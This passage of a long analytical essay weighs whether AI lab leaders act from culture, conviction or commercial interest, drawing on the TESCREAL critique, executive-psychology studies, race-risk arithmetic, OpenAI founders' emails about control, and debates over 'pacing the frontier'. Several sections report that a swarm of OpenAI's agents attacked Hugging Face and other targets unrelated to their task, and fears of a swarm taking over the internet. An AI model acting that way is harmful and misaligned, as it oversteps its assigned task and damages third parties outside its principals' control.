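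The belief that AGI is inevitable is central to the leaders' reasoning because it makes joining the race look nearly harmless. If that belief came more from the surrounding culture than from evidence, so did much of the case for founding a lab. But people who think AGI is inevitable can also point to evidence, since companies and governments in several countries are now spending heavily on the technology, partly because of the race the founders started.

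Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a harsher claim in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres calls transhumanism, the view that people should radically enhance themselves with technology, the backbone of the bundle. Longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who might live in the far future, combines the other parts into a single picture of what the future should be.

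Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL bundle to eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children, and some developed the idea of transcending the human species. Gebru and Torres argue that modern transhumanists revived that idea with genetic engineering and AI, and that discriminatory attitudes about intelligence came with it. Jaiswal (2025) summarizes their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* and reports that they examined leading figures' writings, reports on who funds whom, and histories of the movements. They place both Altman and Musk in the bundle. Musk gave some support for his own inclusion in 2022, when he called a book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy".

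Gebru and Torres also have an engineering objection that doesn't depend on whether transhumanism influenced the founders. They argue that nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything, so they consider AGI inherently unsafe and want researchers to build tools with defined purposes instead. They also think talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as safety organisations while releasing harmful products.

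The genealogy is less secure as an account of motive. A person can want to cure ageing without accepting, or even knowing, what eugenicists once believed. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone who wants to build AGI subscribes to these views, and *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, says only that the framework "motivates much of this goal". Their argument is therefore about a field and its funders. To apply it to one leader, a critic would need evidence that the leader holds the relevant belief and acted on it.

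In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study how such beliefs spread. They describe an *epistemic community*, a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. A student might join a reading group on superintelligence, get career advice from an effective altruist charity, read forecasts on the community's forums, and enter its prize competitions. By the time she takes a job at a lab, the same community has shaped her moral aims and supplied the research she uses to judge them. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, members now work in industry, academia and policy organisations, so their ideas keep reaching public debate.

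This research says more about a lab's staff than about its founders, several of whom were there before the career advisers and the prizes. It does show that agreement among people who share a conviction is less informative than it looks when they also fund, publish and review the research on it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that by working outside universities, these researchers escaped academia's baggage but perhaps gave up some of its strengths. The charge that a lab is a cult goes much further. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) accuses the company of "pious claims" about averting an apocalypse that its own pace brings closer. That is an accusation of hypocrisy, which would not by itself make the company a cult.

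### Same circles, opposite conclusions

Yudkowsky is the main difficulty for any theory that this culture makes people build AGI, because he did more than almost anyone to create the culture and wants to halt the research indefinitely. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Gebru and Torres also place in the bundle, thinks people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan argues that the two men share assumptions, including that AI will largely determine the future and that the world will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. A shared worldview explains why people argue about AI, but it doesn't predict which side they will take.

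Torres accepts that the bundle contains both accelerationists and "doomers", and says they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That disagreement matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to found an AI company, and because it is about facts, evidence could in principle change someone's mind. Torres's own history is a further complication, since Torres spent years as a longtermist before becoming one of the movement's fiercest critics.

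Zuckerberg, by contrast, has no comparable history in the rationalist or effective altruist communities, yet he announced in January 2024 that Meta would try to build general intelligence. By then ChatGPT had shown how much money and attention was at stake. Immersion in those communities is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for someone to try to build AGI, at least once the race is under way. It may have mattered more around 2010 to 2015, when a founder needed an unusual reason to think AGI was possible.

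### Does formation change what executives do?

*Upper Echelons* (1984), by Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason, proposes that because executives face more information than anyone could absorb, their experience and values affect where they look, what they notice and how they interpret it. Two executives with the same reports may in effect respond to different situations. Hambrick and Mason suggested that researchers could use age, education and career history as rough proxies for these differences. Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein later added that an executive's background matters most when the job allows wide discretion. The theory therefore predicts that background matters more for Zuckerberg or Musk, who have voting control, than for a hired manager.

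In *Overconfidence and Early-Life Experiences* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier, Geoffrey Tate and Jon Yan tested the effect of childhood experience on chief executives. They used data on 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994 and singled out chief executives born in the 1920s, who grew up during the Great Depression. These executives avoided debt and relied heavily on their companies' own cash, half a century after the Depression may have made them cautious. But people born in the same decade also share other experiences, so the Depression may not be the whole explanation.

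In *What Doesn't Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving* (2017), Gennaro Bernile, Vineet Bhagwat and Raghavendra Rau studied about 1,500 American-born chief executives and the natural disasters that hit their home counties when they were between 5 and 15. Because disasters hit some counties and not others, the researchers could compare people of the same age who had different childhood experiences. Executives who had lived through moderately deadly disasters ran companies that borrowed more and held less cash than those of executives with no such experience. Executives from the places with the highest death tolls were more cautious. The direction of the effect depended on how severe the disaster was, so an observer who knows only that a leader's early life involved danger can't infer how it affected them.

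Education is a closer comparison than floods for the influence of books and friends. In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (2022), Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire compared companies that appointed a manager with a business degree to similar companies that didn't. Within five years, wages fell by 6% in the United States and 3% in Denmark relative to the comparison companies, while output and investment grew no faster. The managers had stopped sharing gains with workers. Acemoglu and his colleagues found similar effects when the previous manager had died or retired, which makes it less likely that struggling companies were hiring someone to cut pay. They attribute the change to practices and values that managers learn in business school.

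*Managers with and without Style* (2013), by Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce, is less favourable. It examined companies whose chief executives left for reasons such as death or illness, and found that investment and borrowing changed no more after these departures than at other times. Changes were larger when boards had forced the old executive out, which suggests that boards often decide on a new direction and then hire someone to suit it. Founders, however, set a company's direction before there is a board to choose its leader.

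This research makes it reasonable to expect leaders' backgrounds to have some effect on them, similar in size to the effects found on wages and debt. But none of it measured whether ideas about the far future change what a company builds, and it doesn't support the stronger claim that a leader's reading list determined his career.

### When an origin is a reason for doubt

Suppose Amodei would never have founded an AI company if he had lived with different people and read different books. It isn't obvious that this should trouble him. The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised the problem about himself in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). As a graduate student at Oxford, he came to accept the distinction between analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. He could have gone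 to Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction and most students of Cohen's generation rejected it. He concluded that in some sense he believed in the distinction because he had studied at Oxford. This disturbed him, since having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

Roger White replied in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010) that learning where a belief came from often gives less reason to doubt it than it seems to. In Cohen's case, he argued, most of the reason for doubt comes from disagreement. Cohen knew that equally able philosophers had considered the question and reached the opposite view, which would be a reason for doubt even if he had no idea where any of them had studied. Many well-founded beliefs also depend on accidents of biography. A woman who knows about Neptune's moons only because she grew up near an observatory has no reason to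 doubt what she learned, because the accident gave her access to good evidence.

A belief's origin does give a reason to doubt it if that origin would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Suppose two departments teach opposite answers to a question, each to 100 equally able students. If each persuades 90 of them, the students who agree with their teachers are right half the time, so being convinced gives a student no evidence that the answer is right. If instead the department with the right answer persuades 95 and the other only 60, because its arguments are worse, then 95 of the 155 students who agree with their teachers are right (61%), as are 40 of the 45 who disagree (89%).

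People who change their minds against their training are worth listening to if arguments persuaded them, rather than a quarrel or a better offer. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent their careers in academic machine learning, where few colleagues worried about extinction, and both came to fear it publicly in 2023. Their change of mind is evidence that the danger is real, and it owes little to the communities around Yudkowsky. Torres's departure from longtermism is evidence on the other side. Neither Hinton nor Bengio, however, concluded that he should run a company racing to build AGI. The belief that one's own lab must be in the race is held mostly by people who work at such labs, invest in them or move in their founders' circles, so its origin gives more reason for doubt.

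### What "formed, not chosen" would have to mean

If the claim that culture formed a leader's aims means only that those aims have a history, it applies equally to Gebru, Torres, Barbrook and everyone else in the debate. Barbrook has discussed his own essay's debt to Marx and Engels in an interview with Schneider in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023), but pointing out that debt would not refute the essay.

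Saying that a leader's culture formed his aims becomes a criticism if that culture keeps him from correcting a mistake. His circle might have taught him to dismiss certain objections before hearing them, or he might hold on to a conclusion after the reasons he gave for it no longer apply. A critic could check for either fault by looking at how he acts when the facts change. Hassabis gave up his doubts about language models once they succeeded, so his scientific training didn't stop him from changing his mind on that question, though pressure from Google may have helped change it.

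A political objection also remains even if the leaders reason well. A few men who have friends in common and have read similar books are making decisions for people who had no part in forming the leaders' aims. The objection is to how much power the leaders hold, and it would apply to any group this small.

Amodei's comparison with Szilard suggests a more personal test. A leader who builds AGI only because someone reckless might get there first should slow down if that rival turns out to be years behind. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. Nearly all his colleagues stayed and kept working on the bomb even after Germany surrendered.

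## The case that they act on considered conviction

A leader who expects a reckless rival to build powerful AI has a reason, apart from money or admiration, to build it himself. He thinks the technology is coming whether or not he takes part, so the world will be safer if careful people build it first.

Altman held this view before OpenAI existed. In early 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That May, Altman concluded in his "Manhattan Project" email to Musk that someone should build such a system before Google did. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from the court record.

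In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". Hassabis told *The Guardian* in August 2025 that if he had had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer". Musk said in June 2025 that he had held back on AI until he realised it was happening with or without him, and then decided "I'd rather be a participant". Musk made only half of the argument, because he did not claim that his taking part would make anyone safer.

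### The argument in numbers

Suppose a founder believes that if he stays out, somebody else will build powerful AI with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If he joins, his company has a one-in-four chance of getting there first, and he thinks its care would halve the risk to 10%. But one more competitor makes everybody hurry, which adds a percentage point to the risk whoever wins. If he joins, the chance of catastrophe is

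¼ × (10% + 1%) + ¾ × (20% + 1%) = 18.5%.

Joining lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that saves an expected 120 million lives. A founder who trusts these numbers could feel obliged to start a company, even if he hated running one.

Joining lowers the chance of catastrophe only if the extra risk from hurrying is smaller than the company's chance of winning multiplied by its safety advantage over its rivals. Here that limit is ¼ × 10, or 2.5 percentage points. The founder's conclusion therefore depends on two numbers he has to guess. The table shows the chance of catastrophe if he joins, compared with 20% if he stays out.

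| | Hurry adds 1 point | Hurry adds 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| **His company's own risk is 10%** | 18.5% | 21.5% |
| **His company's own risk is 18%** | 20.5% | 23.5% |

Joining is the right choice in only one of the four cases. A founder who thinks his company's risk is 10% when it is really 18% would cause 40 million deaths on average while believing that he was saving 120 million lives.

The claim that AI is coming anyway matters just as much. If there is a 10% chance that nobody else would build it, staying out leaves an 18% risk, and joining at 18.5% becomes the worse choice. This comparison counts only the danger, whereas a founder who expects AI to cure diseases would also count a world without it as a loss. A careful company might also develop safety methods that its rivals copy. If that took two points off the rivals' risk, the total would fall by 1.5 points, bringing the 21.5% case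 down to 20%, the same as the risk of staying out when someone else is certain to build AI.

An estimate in 2015 of how much OpenAI would speed up the race should have allowed for rivals that people from OpenAI might later found, even though nobody could have named Anthropic or xAI at the time. Five labs are already spending heavily, so one company's withdrawal would probably slow the race less today, unless that company was in the lead. The argument therefore justifies staying in the race better than it justifies having entered it.

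There is little evidence about how much safer one lab is than another. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He noted that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had recently hacked the AI company Hugging Face and that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe, but he thought this was "partly a matter of luck". If he is right, Anthropic's safety advantage may be much smaller than its record suggests. And if each leader believes that his own lab is the safest, at most one of them can be right.

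### Cowen's account of sincere rivals

Cowen's September 2026 account makes that kind of mistake easy to understand. In it, Altman, Amodei and Musk sincerely distrust one another with such power. A leader who distrusts his rivals will want to win for the world's sake, and winning will also give him an enormous ability to get things done. Cowen therefore calls the leaders selfish "in a sense", with power rather than money as the reward, and thinks they see little difference between the selfish course and the altruistic one. He doesn't assume they want to coerce anyone. He thinks they do worry about safety, but worry even more about "not being the ones to win the race".

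Cowen proposes judging any theory of the leaders' motives by whether it explains their spending on computing power. That spending kept growing while they talked about slowing down. This counts against the idea that they privately think AI is hype, because computing power is expensive. But a greedy leader, or one whose investors expected growth, would buy it too, so the test can't distinguish Cowen's theory from its main competitors.

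Conviction and the wish to win would lead to different behavior if a careful rival pulled ahead. A leader who cared only that somebody careful built AGI first should then be willing to help that rival. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before OpenAI did, and to assist it instead. OpenAI has never announced that a rival meets this condition, and a leader who distrusts every rival would never have to make that announcement.

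Cowen himself would like all the labs, including Meta and Google, to roughly tie for first place and keep competing. The leaders would then have to share power with rivals they consider unfit to hold it.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote about control

The founders' emails from 2015 to 2018 are a better test of Cowen's theory than interviews, because the founders were writing to one another before OpenAI had a commercial product. Musk's lawsuit made many of these messages public, and the forum post *OpenAI Email Archives* compiles them. OpenAI (2024) also published a selection while defending itself against Musk, so it had a reason to choose messages that made him look bad.

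The fear of a rival was at least partly sincere. In February 2016, Brockman asked Musk how much to offer new researchers. Musk told him to offer more, adding that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won.

In June 2015, Altman sent Musk a plan for governing the technology. A foundation would own it and use it "for the good of the world", and five people would decide what that meant in unclear cases. He suggested Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz, Musk and himself. He also wanted researchers' pay not to depend on what they built, to remove some of the conflict of interest. Musk agreed to everything. The plan shows that Altman took distorting incentives seriously, but it gave him and Musk two of the five seats. Altman also thought that whoever ran the research team probably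 shouldn't sit on the governing board, but he became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019 and had a seat on its board.

One exchange from January 2016 is less flattering. A critic, whose name is hidden in the court documents, warned Musk that giving away AI research could increase the danger. Sutskever replied to his co-founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that for now, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". In March, Brockman drafted a reply to a *Wired* fact-checker in which he admitted that OpenAI might later withhold dangerous technology, but did not mention recruitment.

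The founders argued most sharply about control in 2017, while negotiating over a for-profit company. In August, Shivon Zilis, acting as a go-between, reported that Brockman and Sutskever would insist on an ironclad agreement that no single person could have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company. In September he proposed a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his influence to fall quickly to about 25% as the board grew to sixteen members.

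Brockman and Sutskever answered on 20 September in an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They offered to give up equity and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, if Musk would work with them. But they feared that he would keep absolute control once AGI was close, whatever he intended now. They reminded him of his fear that Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator instead. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and that "Discussions are over".

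In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever questioned Altman's motives. They told him they did not understand why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, since his stated reasons had changed. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. Altman replied to the group only that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Two days later, Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and found some of their messages childish.

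At the trial in 2026, Altman testified that Musk had said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. According to Bloomberg, Altman described a "particularly hair-raising moment" when the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, and Musk suggested it might pass to his children. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the founders felt no single person should control AGI.

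Musk answered that he could have started OpenAI as an ordinary company but deliberately chose a nonprofit "for the public good", to create a "counterpoint" to Google. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that each side accused the other of seeking control. It also reports that the judge remarked that Musk was building a company in "the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

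Altman also testified that Musk left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI, not over a matter of principle. According to Quartz (2026), he cited an email in which Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering against Google at zero. Musk sent that email in December 2018, ten months after he resigned, but in January 2018 he had already written that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" and proposed a merger with Tesla.

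These documents fit Cowen's theory well. While OpenAI was still a nonprofit, Musk feared Hassabis, and Brockman and Sutskever feared Musk and had doubts about Altman. But the founders responded to their fears differently. Brockman and Sutskever offered to limit their own power in writing, while Musk, on Altman's account, would not. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI must not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", and that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He listed this under keeping the moral high ground, which he called OpenAI's "biggest tool", so even his most principled email had a competitive purpose.

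### Critics who reject the reasoning

Yoshua Bengio thinks that a leader could be sincere and still be wrong. In October 2026 he published an open letter to AI researchers, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (Bengio, 2026). He described the American companies' claims that they must beat China, and that each must beat the others because only it would deploy AI morally. He rejected both claims because, he argued, neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. In the calculation above, this means that the careful company is hardly safer than its rivals, so joining does little except add to the hurry.

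Bengio also questioned whether the race is beyond the leaders' control. Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that "We have a choice in front of us", but Bengio thought the chief executives weren't acting as though they believed it. Umoh reported that Altman had also suggested that month that leading labs were discussing collective action. If a few companies can agree to slow down, the present speed of AI development is not inevitable, and the leaders' main premise, that AI is coming anyway, is partly a prediction about their own behaviour.

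Bengio has something to gain as well. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI, and told researchers in his letter that it needed "people like you". He admitted that there are real reasons to stay at a lab, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. If everyone who worries about safety took his advice, the labs might become less careful. But he described how he had once believed whatever let him keep doing the work he loved, and he asked researchers to check whether they are doing the same.

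Yudkowsky and Soares go further than Bengio. They believe that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it, so a careful company would be no safer than a careless one. They also doubt that the leaders have taken in the risks they themselves describe, and think people at the labs have become used to a level of danger that any mature engineering profession would reject. Engineers usually aim to keep a bridge's risk of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, which is at least ten thousand times lower than the 10% to 25% that Amodei has given for a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation.

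Amodei could reply that an engineer can refuse to build a bridge, whereas he expects others to build AI if he refuses. The comparison with bridges therefore doesn't refute the central argument. It does show that the argument depends on the claim that AI is "coming anyway", since a 10% risk would otherwise be indefensible.

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that beating China is an excuse researchers thought of later, since OpenAI's founders did not give that reason when they began. The founders' emails partly support this. Altman's first message to Musk named Google, and China appears in July 2017, when Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's AI plans and called it "another reason to change course". China's ambitions really had grown, so the new reason isn't necessarily an excuse. But leaders who justify the same conclusion with a different rival should expect people to wonder whether they reached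 it because of any rival.

### The same risk with a larger prize

A leader and a member of the public can agree completely about the danger and still have opposite interests. Mironov (2026), in *Motivations and incentives around AGI*, imagines a button that creates AGI, with a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of great prosperity. If people survive, an ordinary person gets a share of the prosperity, while the head of the company that succeeds might also get more power than anyone has ever had.

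Suppose each person's present life is worth 1 to them and death is worth 0. Pressing the button is in their interest only if success would make their life worth more than 1.25, since 80% of 1.25 is 1. Someone who expects a life 10% better should refuse, because the gamble is worth only 0.88 to them, while a leader who expects a life twice as good should press, because it is worth 1.6 to him. Neither has made a mistake about AI, but the leader would be taking the risk on behalf of people who would refuse it.

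Age can divide people in a similar way. In another of Mironov's examples, building AGI in three years carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, while pausing until year fifteen cuts that risk to 5%. If people survive, AGI has a 20% chance of curing ageing either way. Without the pause, anyone who lives to see AGI has a 16% chance of reaching the cure. With the pause, the chance is 19% for someone sure to live fifteen years, but only 9.5% for a 75-year-old with a 50% chance of living that long, so a selfish young person should prefer the pause but a selfish old person might not.

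These differences give a leader a conflict of interest that would remain even if he owned no shares and his forecasts were perfect, but they don't show that any leader is selfish. The leaders Cowen describes are especially exposed to this conflict, because the prize they believe they would use well also makes the gamble attractive.

### Whether people know why they act

Even leaders who sincerely report their reasons may be wrong about what motivated them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position, and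 nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Those whose list included "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand, or because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that participants' explanations were usually much like the guesses of people who had only heard the situation described. They concluded that participants were applying the same common-sense theories of behaviour that an outsider would use, and were not looking inward at all.

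Later critics thought this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) pointed out that participants in such an experiment see only one version of it, so they cannot know what they would have done in the other. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that people can report accurately what they are thinking at the time, and go wrong mainly when someone later asks them why they acted. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) questioned the stocking study itself. Shoppers may have looked along the row and settled on the last pair because nothing earlier was better. If so, they were right to say that position was not their reason.

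Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and often gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. But when Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) first had an interviewer help people recall in detail how they had chosen, people detected 80% of the swaps, compared with about a third without that help.

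Choosing between two faces takes seconds and matters little, whereas a founder may think for months about whether to start a lab and is likely to know many of his reasons. But he can't easily know whether those reasons would have persuaded him if they had pointed to staying out, and asking him again in an interview won't answer that question. On Ericsson and Simon's account, emails and journals from the time should be better evidence than testimony given nine years later.

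"Honest Thoughts" contains a rare example of people noticing such an influence on themselves. After about six weeks of negotiating with Musk, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They said they had not pressed him about control of AGI because they thought their equity was good enough. Brockman's journal supports the admission, since that August he had asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars.

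## Whether their warnings about AI are a commercial strategy

Leaders may not know whether profit shaped their beliefs, but they choose when and how to announce them. Many critics therefore make a more specific charge than greed, that AI companies warn of catastrophe because the warnings are good for business.

### Four ways that alarm could pay

One theory is that AI companies warn about the dangers of their models to make them seem powerful. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) wrote that Anthropic doesn't need to invent a marketing department because it already has one, "existential risk". A customer who hears that a model might take over the internet may conclude that it can handle routine work such as invoices. People made the same complaint in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, which made headlines.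 OpenAI released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Another theory is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm companies are doing now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued this in March 2023, in reply to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They wanted people to focus on exploited workers, fake media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

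The most popular theory is that the companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, published in the British newspaper *Byline Times*, Ahmed (2026) similarly accused AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big business created these rules and so already controls them.

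Rules can hurt small companies in this way because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 20% of its revenue on compliance. Anthropic would spend about 0.015%, since it would take in about $68 billion a year at its pace in the third quarter of 2026.

In September 2026 critics also accused the companies of wanting a cartel. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back new products, and an agreement to slow down might violate it. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column in The Patriot Post, told the companies to stop pretending that the law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but they also proposed a way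 to structure safety talks without an exemption.

### What Amodei asked for in September 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, set off the cartel charge. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow the improvement of AI models. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

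He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it.

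Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. The agreement among labs depends on government support because some forms of it are, as Amodei acknowledged, "legally challenging". The international step depends on China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Amodei also said that pacing does not mean halting training.

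Altman, Musk and Hassabis had agreed within hours, according to Trent. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, also reported that heads of other large AI companies had joined the call. Joining committed them to little, since nobody had said how fast was too fast. Two months later, the policy writer Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still thought the problem with pacing was that "no one knows what that means".

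The timing of Amodei's September essay made people suspicious because Anthropic filed to sell shares six weeks later. But the essay also came days after Jacob Coxon resigned over safety, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from a late-July open letter. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs had signed the letter. The essay's timing is consistent with his wanting to impress investors, reassure his staff or respond to the Hugging Face attack.

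In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but says that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Anthropic would be asking the government to require testing that the company already does. Karpf also notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

Karpf was especially critical of the evaluators. Governments place supervisors in banks' offices and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic would be inviting its own evaluators. He predicted that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff beside them would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that evaluators on equal pay would depend on funders with a stake in it. This worry is reasonable, given the experiments in which auditors' private estimates leaned towards their clients. Still, the commitment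 went further than anything the other leaders had to promise when they endorsed the essay, and by the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

### Fear among people with nothing to sell

Alexander considers all the theories of a corporate plot "clearly false". His first reason is that experts with no company to promote are also worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

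Grace's team got similar answers a year earlier from 2,778 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more, depending on the question's wording. Only about 15% of the researchers invited to that earlier survey took part, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Experts in building AI also have no proven skill at forecasting its effects. But the surveys make it hard to believe that companies invented the fear, because hundreds of academics with no AI products to sell would have had to pick it up from the companies' marketing.

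Alexander also names individuals, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Alexander counts Hinton as unaffiliated, though he worked at Google until he quit in 2023 to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, risking the loss of about $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If Amodei's financial stake is a reason to discount his warnings, the same reasoning applies to LeCun's view.

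Some of these independent experts think Amodei asks for too little. In a follow-up essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small" and that a pause would be "infeasible and undesirable". Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, disagreed the next day. Its researcher Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible to buy time for an international deal, since making the risk very small would take many years. If a company were exaggerating the danger for profit, one would expect outsiders to accuse it of overstatement, but these critics accuse Amodei of understating the danger.

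### What Amodei said in 2013 and 2017

Alexander's second argument is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. His best evidence is a 62-page transcript of a conversation on 27 October 2013, in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others discussed the strategy of Yudkowsky's research institute and debated how to reduce the risk from superintelligence. OpenAI was founded two years later and Anthropic more than seven years later, so Amodei could not have been advertising a product.

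Evidence from 2017 is more useful for judging the September essay because it covers Amodei's preferred remedy as well as his fear. Amodei then worked at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. In July he told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that labs form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told *The New Yorker* that Brockman kept returning to the question "How do we win?" Hedley's account is one man's memory of a meeting, but it agrees with the podcast about what Amodei's side wanted.

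Nine years before Anthropic sold shares, when Amodei had no market lead to protect, he already wanted labs to hold back together. This is strong evidence against the theory that he came up with pacing to protect Anthropic. It doesn't explain why he waited until September 2026 to demand it publicly. He says a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

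Altman has been less consistent. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay about the age of AI did not mention extinction. He may have changed his mind as the technology developed. But OpenAI was raising ever larger sums during those years, so if warnings helped sell AI, he would have had more reason to give them.

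### Whether alarm is good for business

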